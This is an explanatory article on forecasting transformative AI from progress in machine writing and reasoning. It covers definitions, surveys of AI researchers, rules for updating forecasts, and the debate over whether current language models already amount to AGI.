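# Forecasting transformative AI from progress in human-level writing and reasoning

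## What is being forecast, and how a writing milestone bears on it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasters have tried for years to estimate when it will arrive. Nobody can measure directly how near it is, so many of them track smaller achievements, such as a program that writes a passable school essay or proves a publishable theorem. They have paid particular attention to writing. AI systems could write essays sooner than most surveyed researchers expected, but forecasters who agree on this still differ by decades about when transformative AI will arrive.

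Forecasters disagree partly about the facts and partly about how to revise the predicted date of one event when another arrives early. Much of the disagreement also comes from people using the same few words for different events.

### What the words mean

The term "transformative AI" (TAI) comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which AI can meet in any of three ways. First, it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing another technology that drives such a transition. Second, it could perform, unaided and at roughly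 human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Third, an AI-based technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself drive the transition. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to speed up technology on that scale would therefore qualify, even if it lacked many other human abilities, such as simple manual skills.

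The scale is easy to underestimate. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who met the definition misread it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually means something much smaller. On Muehlhauser's chart of six measures of human empowerment and well-being, the change after the industrial revolution is much larger than anything the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars produced. Other authors also use the term for smaller changes. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, apply it to any advance that could affect society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways, and their examples include language models that corrupt the online information ecosystem. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes several levels of transformative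 change and places the effects AI was already having on business and surveillance far below Karnofsky's standard.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but the exact threshold varies by author. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, define it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) forecasts "Exceptional AGI", which must match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A third approach borrows from psychometrics and scores models on ten cognitive domains. Sarma and colleagues note that, on this measure, GPT-4 was 27 percent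 of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57 percent. They think differences like these explain much, but by no means all, of the apparent disagreement over dates. People with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023 about two other milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding work such as jury service, where being human is itself the qualification. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when machines could meet the same standard in every occupation. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases.

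Respondents put FAOL about seventy years after HLMI, even though the two events should in theory nearly coincide, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the FAOL question alone followed a series of questions about particular jobs. Some respondents may also have factored in adoption despite its exclusion. Because forecasts for such similar events can differ this much, it is useful to check exactly which event a forecast concerns.

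Adoption matters because a capability can exist for a long time before it changes anything outside the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability existence begins when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when people have worked the ability into widely used products and routines. The onset of societal transformation comes when the effects on productivity, labor markets or national security are large enough to measure. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and Sarma and colleagues warn against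 assuming that the old lags will hold.

AGI and HLMI belong to the capability stage. TAI in Karnofsky's rough sense belongs to the last stage, but his detailed test can be met earlier, because its clause about jobs requires only that AI be *capable* of doing the work for about what it costs to employ people. A forecaster who relies on that clause could declare TAI years before one who waits to see the economy change.

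A milestone is a specific, checkable task that AI either has or has not achieved, such as writing a high-school history essay. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year, if it chose to. The gap is the time from a milestone to AGI or TAI, and the choice of endpoint can affect the forecast more than anything else. If adoption is slow, AGI might arrive five years after the essay milestone and TAI thirty years after it.

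The systems that reached the writing milestone are language models. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Loss* measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave probability p to the piece that came next, its loss on that piece is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large body of text. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 percent gives a loss of 4.6. *Compute* is the number of calculations that go into training or running a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Some authors, including Sarma and colleagues, also use the word "compute" loosely for the hardware that does the calculating.

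### Why writing became a signpost

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, at first a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is which. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing chose typed messages to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones and to let the interrogator ask about almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a long addition and a chess endgame. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Chatbots have since met this standard in controlled trials.

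Turing quotes the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that nobody could agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied by imagining an oral exam in which the machine was questioned line by line about its sonnet. He doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine an easy contrivance if its answers were satisfactory. Both men were arguing about minds, and neither was predicting economic upheaval. Later forecasters added the inference that a machine that writes like a person will remake the world.

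For decades the question stayed hypothetical, because machine prose tended to become incoherent within a few sentences. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a model OpenAI trained simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It generated coherent paragraphs and showed some rudimentary ability in reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarizing, without being trained specifically for any of them. These other abilities did as much as the prose to make writing a milestone for forecasters. Since one simple method had produced them all, better writing might be a sign of more general ability.

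Surveys of AI progress have used writing tasks as milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, treats milestones such as writing a best-selling novel as a concrete way to judge progress in the field. Another milestone was writing a high-school history essay. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), machine-learning experts surveyed in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, expected this to take years. By 2026, most of the prose in RAND's own study of AGI forecasting was machine-generated, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. Human researchers directed the work, checked the drafts and removed references to papers that did not exist.

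### Reasoning from level and reasoning from speed

People draw two quite different inferences from the machine-written essay, often in the same breath.

One way to forecast from a writing milestone is to estimate how much progress toward general ability remains once AI can write essays. This works only if AI acquires human abilities in a roughly known order. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, describes how convenient that would be. AI would pass a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to a doctorate and Nobel-worthy research, at a pace regular enough to project the last step decades ahead. Karnofsky calls this kind of progress "polite" and does not think forecasters can count on it. Machines played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. AI might instead match the abilities of larger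 and larger brains, first insects, then mice and monkeys, and reach a fourth-grader's level only near the very end. Experts also disagree about how much progress a given result represents. Karnofsky recalls one AI researcher calling a new result huge while another dismissed it as minor.

That is a serious objection to ranking an essay by how hard people find it to write. It has less force against a forecaster who tracks a measurable underlying quantity. Karnofsky compares this to water that has warmed from 70°F to 150°F. There are no bubbles and no trend in bubbles, but anyone who knows that water boils at 212°F can predict them. For AI, the hard part is finding the right quantity to measure, and then the level at which AI would become transformative.

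The other inference is that because AI could write essays sooner than expected, the remaining milestones may also arrive early. *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an entry in an essay contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that if progress generally surprises the site's forecasters, they should shorten their timelines. The essay reviews nine fields and finds a clear surprise in two, programming and the video game StarCraft, and a partial one in image generation. On the day AI beat a StarCraft professional, the community still expected that win to be six months away. Protein folding and poker brought no surprise, and progress on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* was slower than forecast. The essay acknowledges that it set no threshold for "surprise" in advance and that a well-calibrated forecaster errs in both directions about equally often. Early arrivals are therefore evidence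 of a general bias only to the extent that they outnumber late ones.

A longer tally would not solve a deeper problem. AI can reach an essay-writing milestone early because the whole field is moving faster than forecasters assumed, or because the essay was easier than they assumed. Only the first is a good reason to expect TAI sooner. If the essay was easier, it was a weaker sign of general ability than the forecaster believed, and more progress is still needed. Someone reasoning from speed alone would then move their TAI forecast earlier when, if anything, they should move it later.

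### Necessary, sufficient or merely correlated

Both inferences also depend on how the milestone is connected to TAI. The milestone may be necessary, so that TAI cannot come without it. It may be sufficient, so that once AI can do the task, TAI has arrived or is bound to follow. Or the two may only be correlated, tending to arrive near each other because they share causes, such as growth in compute.

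The essay is necessary for HLMI by definition, since "every task" includes writing essays. It is not necessary for TAI, because a system that transformed the world through surveillance might never write a paragraph, though one that did a scientist's whole job would presumably have to write up the results. The claim that the essay is sufficient is far stronger. It is hard to make about TAI, which requires an effect on the world that no essay has had, but it is at least arguable about AGI, if writing well on any subject already takes the full range of human understanding.

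Cremer and Whittlestone propose a way to make such connections explicit. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event and draw arrows between them. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B, and it can also mean that B is impossible without A. The milestones to watch, which they call "canaries", are those with many outgoing arrows and those that form a bottleneck. They applied this method to HLMI, using interviews in which 25 experts had named the main limitations of machine learning, and identified three candidates: representations that break an input into separate, reusable parts; flexible memory; and the ability to reason about things not visible in the data. Essay writing is not on the list, but this settles little about essays, because they drew the map themselves and call it far from definitive. Still, a milestone can be famous without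 much other progress depending on it. They also caution that the lag after a canary may be very short.

Researchers now seem to prefer indicators that are more directly connected to transformative AI. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), coding ability was the most concrete near-term indicator. It came up eight times in the 22 interviews that discussed what would change people's minds. Coding is an appealing indicator because AI that codes well can help build its successor.

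Once AI has passed a necessary milestone, nobody can go on citing its absence as a reason to think TAI far off. How much a forecast should move depends on how doubtful the milestone had been. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, provide a clean case to work with. They divided the road to "transformative AGI", by which they mean something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, into necessary steps of software, hardware and politics. For each step they estimated the probability of success by 2043, given success in the steps before it, and then multiplied:

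P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Their estimates ranged from 16 to 95 percent, and the product was 0.4 percent. The forecast is old, but its structure is still useful. If one step now succeeds, its factor becomes 1 and the forecast depends only on the remaining steps. This is the same as dividing the product by the factor's old value. Success at a step given 95 percent would raise the total from 0.4 to 0.42 percent, while success at one given 16 percent would raise it to 2.5 percent. An achievement that everyone expected therefore changes the forecast very little, even if it was a necessary step. If the step also comes early, the others have more time before the deadline, so their odds improve too.

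### Three ways to move a date

Forecasting dates requires a separate rule. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to write the essay in year 10 and TAI to arrive 35 years later, in year 45. AI instead writes the essay in year 7. When should the forecaster now expect TAI?

If the remaining work can start only when the essay is done, and takes as long as it would have anyway, the gap stays fixed and TAI moves to year 42 (7 + 35).

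Suppose instead that a common rate governs both events, perhaps because compute drives both. The field took 7 years to do what was expected to take 10, so the remaining work should also take 0.7 times as long as expected. The remaining 35 years shrink to 24.5, and TAI arrives at about year 31.5.

If the two are instead unrelated, the date stays at year 45. The essay might have been easier than it looked, or the main obstacle might be something else, such as robotics, that doesn't depend on the ability to write essays.

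| Rule | TAI date if the essay comes in year *m* | Essay three years early (*m* = 7) | Essay three years late (*m* = 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap | *m* + 35 | 42 | 48 |
| Common rate | 4.5 × *m* | 31.5 | 58.5 |
| Unrelated | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The essay came three years early, and the resulting forecasts are 13.5 years apart. Each year by which the essay is early brings TAI forward by one year with a fixed gap, by four and a half with a common rate, and not at all if the two are unrelated. If a critic objects that the year-7 essay was poor and that AI really reached the milestone in year 8, TAI moves from year 42 to 43 with a fixed gap and from 31.5 to 36 with a common rate. Both changes are less than half the 10.5 years that separate those two rules in year 7. Settling whether an essay was good enough would therefore leave most of the disagreement about TAI unresolved.

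The last column of the table is a check on enthusiasm, because anyone who uses a common rate to move their TAI forecast earlier when AI reaches a milestone early must also move it later by as much when AI is late.

Forecasters use the common-rate rule in practice. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) applies a version of it to the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would put the same transition between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in training compute and human labor, which moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August 2026 it had raised its estimate to roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. These forecasts rest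 on real measurements, but they also assume that later stages will share the pace of earlier ones, which grading past predictions cannot establish.

### Where forecasters part company

Much of what people believe about human-level writing and TAI consists of one of these rules and reasons for preferring it. Six views imply something definite about the gap. The traditional view, common among survey respondents, is that decades separate human-level writing from general AI. The opposite view is that human-level writing and reasoning already amount to AGI, so the gap to AGI is zero. The third is that the arrival date can be estimated from the steady improvement of language models at prediction, and the fourth is that it can be estimated from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The fifth and most urgent is that reasoning systems will soon automate AI research, after which past rates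 of progress will not be a guide. The sixth, by contrast, is that missing abilities and slow adoption will keep the gap long. Skeptics reject all such forecasts because they think passing a milestone reveals little about what remains.

They disagree on three questions of fact: whether AI writing has reached human level, whether the milestones came in the order forecasters expected, and whether skill at reasoning is leading to automated research and economic change.

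## The view that human-level writing comes decades before general AI

AI researchers have usually forecast that machines will write a good school essay decades before they can do everything people do. Four surveys since 2016 have collected more than 4,000 responses. The surveys asked for dates but never for the gap itself, so the gap is calculated by subtracting one group forecast from another. How reliable the result is depends on how the surveys produced those dates.

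### Four surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the earliest of the four surveys in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. They asked a random subset about each milestone, so only 42 people estimated when AI would write the high-school history essay and 27 estimated when it would write the bestselling novel.

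*Forecasting AI Progress* surveyed authors from the same two conferences in 2019. Of the 2,652 authors contacted, 524 responded and 296 gave usable forecasts. The survey used a looser definition of human-level AI, which required machines to beat the median paid human at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. It asked when someone would achieve each milestone and make it public, whereas the other surveys asked when the milestone would become feasible.

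Grace and colleagues repeated their survey, largely unchanged, in the summer of 2022 (738 respondents) and in October 2023 (2,778 respondents). For the 2023 round, they offered authors from six publication venues $50 each to take part, and 15 percent did. Each task received about 250 estimates.

Every forecast starts as three points. A respondent might give a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 60. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these points, using a gamma distribution, which has one parameter for its shape and one for its scale. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys they then averaged the curves:

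F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to the milestone arriving within *t* years, and the headline date is the year in which F reaches 50 percent. The 2019 team instead took the median of each parameter across respondents and drew one curve from the two medians, which reduces the influence of outliers. With either method the curve eventually rises to 100 percent, so it cannot represent the view that the milestone may never come.

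### The forecasts and the gaps they imply

Each date below is the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | Essay | Bestselling novel | HLMI | FAOL | Essay to HLMI | Novel to HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2026 | 2049 | 2061 | 2138 | 35 years | 12 years |
| 2019 | – | 2034 | 2060 | – | – | 26 years |
| 2022 | – | – | 2060 | 2164 | – | – |
| 2023 | 2033 or earlier | 2033 or earlier | 2047 | 2116 | 14 years or more | 14 years or more |

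The 2016 figures are the classic statement of the view. Respondents expected the essay in 9.6 years and HLMI in 45, a gap of about 35 years. The gap between the essay and FAOL was 112 years. For 2023, only a minimum gap is available, because Grace and colleagues plotted the essay and novel forecasts without tabulating them. They did list the six tasks, out of 39, that respondents expected to take more than ten years, and neither the essay nor the novel was among them. Respondents therefore expected the essay at least 14 years before HLMI and at least 83 years before FAOL.

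The novel is a much less reliable starting point than the essay. In 2016, respondents expected AI to write a novel good enough to reach the *New York Times* bestseller list in 33 years. When the 2019 team re-analyzed the 2016 answers using its own method of combining them, the novel moved from 2049 to 2059 and HLMI from 2061 to 2058. On those figures, machines would do every task better than people a year before they could write a bestseller, which is one of those tasks. Such contradictions are unsurprising, since only 27 people dated the novel and a different group dated HLMI, but they make the 12-year gap in the table weak evidence that the novel would come first.

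The dates are also midpoints of very wide distributions. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI arriving within 9 years, slightly before the date by which it gave the essay an even chance. In 2023 it gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027. Researchers as a group thought a long gap likely but did not rule out a short one.

### Why a long gap might be right

A school essay is an easy task for AI. The essay in the survey had to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, on a question such as how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. Such an essay is a few pages long at most, and a system that learns by predicting text has many essays, textbooks and encyclopedia articles to learn from. A teacher can also give a high grade to an essay with one weak paragraph or a doubtful date.

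HLMI doesn't allow this leeway, because it requires success at *every* task. One of the survey's tasks was to install the electrical wiring in a new house, where a single bad connection can start a fire. Another was to carry out a machine-learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference, which would require the system to find out something nobody had yet written down. In 2023, respondents expected AI to be able to do the wiring in 17 years and the research paper in 19.

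The word "every" also has a mathematical consequence. HLMI arrives only when the last task falls, so its date is the latest of all the separate dates:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

The latest of many uncertain dates tends to fall after the best estimate for any one of them. Suppose ten hard tasks each have an independent 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2040. The chance that all ten are feasible by then is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. For an even chance of all ten, each would need a probability of about 93 percent. Real tasks are not independent, because a better general method helps with many of them at once. This moves the expected date for all ten closer to the date for the hardest one, but never earlier than it. Someone who is confident that even one human task will take forty years should therefore expect HLMI to take at least that long, however well machines write.

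This is a good argument, but the survey answers fit it only loosely. In 2016 the task expected to take longest was proving and generating theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, at 43.4 years, and HLMI was expected less than two years later, at 45. In 2023 the forecasts were 22 years for the same task and 24 for HLMI. Respondents also expected HLMI three years before AI could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. These forecasts can be consistent, since HLMI requires machines only to outdo human workers, who might never solve the problem either. Still, if respondents had reasoned carefully about the last of thousands of tasks, they would probably have predicted a longer gap between the hardest tasks they had just considered and HLMI.

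Nearly 34 years of the 35-year gap in the 2016 forecasts lay between the essay and publishable mathematics. The traditional view was therefore largely a belief about how much harder mathematical research is than essay writing. If that belief was wrong, most of the reason for the gap disappears.

### Every task and every job

The forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) are a bigger problem for the surveys. They should nearly match the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they were 77 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. Grace and colleagues suggest explanations, some more plausible than others.

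If the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ because only the HLMI question ruled out a major disruption to science, those answering about FAOL must have noticed the omission and expected a disruption large enough to delay it by about seventy years. If they were thinking of adoption instead, they expected employers to keep hiring people for most of a century after machines can do the work better and more cheaply. Some may believe that, but it is a strong claim, and it is mostly about economics rather than AI.

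Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have pictured "tasks" as mental work and "occupations" as including physical work. The task forecasts are evidence against this being the full explanation. In 2023, respondents expected AI to fold laundry and assemble LEGO sets within ten years, and to wire a house in 17. Respondents who expected robots to do these things so soon had little reason to add seven decades for manual work.

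The most plausible explanation is the examples that respondents saw first. Before the HLMI question, many had been estimating when AI would manage narrow tasks such as Atari games and laundry. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then had to name a job likely to be among the last automated. They most often chose computing and mathematical jobs, the category closest to their own. Thinking about a whole job brings to mind the judgment and loosely defined responsibilities that a list of tasks leaves out. In 2023 the combined forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the one for HLMI, although both jobs consist of tasks.

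The FAOL date is far off and unstable, and it depends partly on extrapolation. Respondents who were asked for probabilities at set dates gave none beyond 50 years, so any later date for them comes from the fitted curves. There is still reason to keep it, because FAOL respondents may have been the more careful group. They had just thought about the hardest cases, as the argument from "every" implies they should. The surveys don't show which question better captures what researchers believe about general AI, so the traditional view covers gaps from about 14 years to more than 80.

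### How the wording and the sample move the date

A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. Every timing question in the surveys takes one of two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents say how many years it will take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. In the fixed-years form, they give a probability for each of several set intervals, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a settled view would give consistent answers to both forms, but in 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put HLMI 17 years away and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away.

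That difference of 17 years is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Nobody has established which form gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight the two equally. Even the fixed-years answer in 2023 was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift toward earlier dates doesn't depend on which form is used. As a third method, the survey asked people how long they had worked in their part of the field and what share of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. A field that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would, at a constant pace, take twenty years to cover all of it. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI when asked directly and far below the 93 for FAOL. This is only a rough check, since no particular number of subfields reaching human level amounts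 to HLMI.

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. In 2023, the Asian group still expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. Researchers in industry, who may see the newest systems first, were underrepresented in the 2023 survey. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, which eases concern about ideological bias but also means that many of the dates were quick guesses. By contrast, half of a group described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected HLMI by 2030. Most of its members had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

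Researchers may not hold any belief about the gap between human-level writing and general AI. If they thought of essays and novels as steps toward general AI, those who expected the steps early should also have expected human-level AI early. *Forecasting AI Progress* found no statistically significant correlation between the two kinds of forecast. Each milestone had only about 36 forecasts, so a modest correlation could have been missed, but the result doesn't support the idea that respondents based one date on the other.

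Researchers' revisions between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT appeared, are more informative. If they believed in a fixed gap between human-level essays and HLMI, the two forecasts should have moved by about the same amount. Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities form, the essay forecast fell by about 1.2 years, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while the HLMI forecast fell by about 12.5 years, which narrowed the gap. Across all 32 tasks common to both surveys, the average shift was one year, and 11 of the tasks moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about general AI directly, without first revising their milestone forecasts much.

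### The view in 2026

Some people still believe in a long gap, even though AI can now write capably. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a US government tournament on forecasting world events, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute asked the panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

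The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they expected this if it happened at all. The median probability was 80 percent among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

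The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they sound earlier than the overall forecast. An 80 percent chance of AGI this century, with half of that chance falling by 2050, implies about a 40 percent chance by 2050. Experts put three-quarters of the chance before 2065, which implies about 60 percent by then. Combining medians is only approximate, but it puts the experts' overall even-odds date between 2050 and 2065. The 2023 survey had put HLMI at 2047, even though HLMI includes physical work and must cost less than human labor. Part of the difference may come from requiring a majority of the panel to agree, which could happen well after the system exists.

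The panel has nonetheless become more impressed with AI. It rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24 percent chance and level 10 an 11 percent chance, for a combined 35 percent chance of an impact on roughly the scale that defines TAI. The same multiplication as before puts their chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20 percent. The comparison mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that experts can expect a long wait for AGI and a shorter one for TAI.

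The panel's dates may be too late. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success. On May 8, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours. One benchmark result does not refute a forecast for 2050, but most of the progress the experts expected for the year had happened before the survey closed.

Forecasters on Metaculus have moved further. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median date for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus also has separate questions for "weakly general" and "general" AI, which give another measure of the gap. The weaker standard combines written tests with a video game, while the stronger one also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The time between those two dates is therefore partly a forecast about robotics, not just about the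 distance from fluent writing to general reasoning.

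## The view that human-level writing and reasoning already amount to AGI

Some researchers think the large language models (LLMs) that write and reason at a human level are already AGI. Four scholars at UC San Diego, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, make the best-known argument for this view. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too."

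The idea predates their article. Noema's essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had predicted that people would one day regard the language models of its time as the first true AGI, much as they now regard ENIAC (1945) as the first general-purpose electronic computer. By September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Chen and colleagues explain what they mean, so their version is the one worth examining.

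### Judging machines by the standard for people

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think the clear cases are enough to work with. For example, a person has general intelligence, while a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it is good at arithmetic. People infer intelligence in others from conversation, behavior and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

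They also reject several requirements that they think critics impose only on AI. Writing about the article for the university, Erika Johnson explains that a system need not be perfect or master every subject, since no individual human does either. It also need not work like a human brain or surpass people, which would make it superintelligent. People can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but nobody thinks this makes human intelligence less general.

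The evidence comes in three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had already reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third for AGI, because very few humans reach it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify it. The proof arguably belongs in the superhuman tier, although, as AGI Society notes, it came from an internal model stronger than Astra, and several systems together may be able to do things that no single one of them can.

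This argument's weak step is inferring general ability from test results. A teenager who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also do simple sums and follow a recipe, because these abilities tend to go together in people, though they do so less reliably in models. In Hassabis and Manyika (2026), *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, says that systems able to solve very hard olympiad problems could still fail at elementary mathematics if someone posed the question slightly differently. An olympiad medal is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a teenager, and a fair comparison would test the model more widely.

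### Four objections and the replies

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. The most familiar is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them and so must fail on truly new problems. That prediction has held up poorly as models have solved problems that nobody had solved before. Chen and colleagues complain that sceptics revise their hypotheses after every such success, always predicting failure just beyond what AI has achieved so far, and call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

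Other critics say that LLMs have a model only of words, not of the physical world. Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can answer counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if the situation changed. By that standard, a system that can work out which parts of a bridge would fail if one cable snapped has a model of the bridge. This reply will not satisfy anyone who agrees with the philosopher John Searle that a program could manipulate symbols correctly and still understand nothing. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Ali Hasan notes that Chen and colleagues do not address Searle's argument.

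They reply that models now hallucinate, or confidently state falsehoods, less often than before, and that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. That is a good answer to the complaint that models make mistakes, but a better complaint is that models are poor at recognizing when they are likely to be mistaken. A 2025 study by Loru and colleagues had people and LLMs rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when the material explicitly flagged the uncertainty.

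The objection most relevant to forecasting concerns agency. Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare such a system to the Oracle of Delphi, which could count as intelligent even if it spoke only when consulted. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that general intelligence may well require a system to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The oracle example shows that a system can be intelligent without taking the initiative, but not whether it can be *generally* intelligent, which depends on what "general" includes.

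### The case that generality is still missing

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues have lowered the standard for AGI. The paper is a longer version of a reply that *Nature* published as *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, and later accounts also stressed open-ended learning and reliable performance in unfamiliar situations. Quattrociocchi and colleagues see no evidence that any system has met those standards.

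Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that benchmarks can't supply evidence of general ability. A benchmark tests a narrow skill without its real-world context, so a high score may reflect either general ability or familiarity with that kind of question. Developers also have a financial incentive to train on the test itself or on synthetic data that closely resembles it. The researchers cite medical studies in which models still gave accurate answers when key inputs were missing, which suggests that the models weren't using those inputs. The models also became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by using conversational tricks and exploiting its judges' gullibility.

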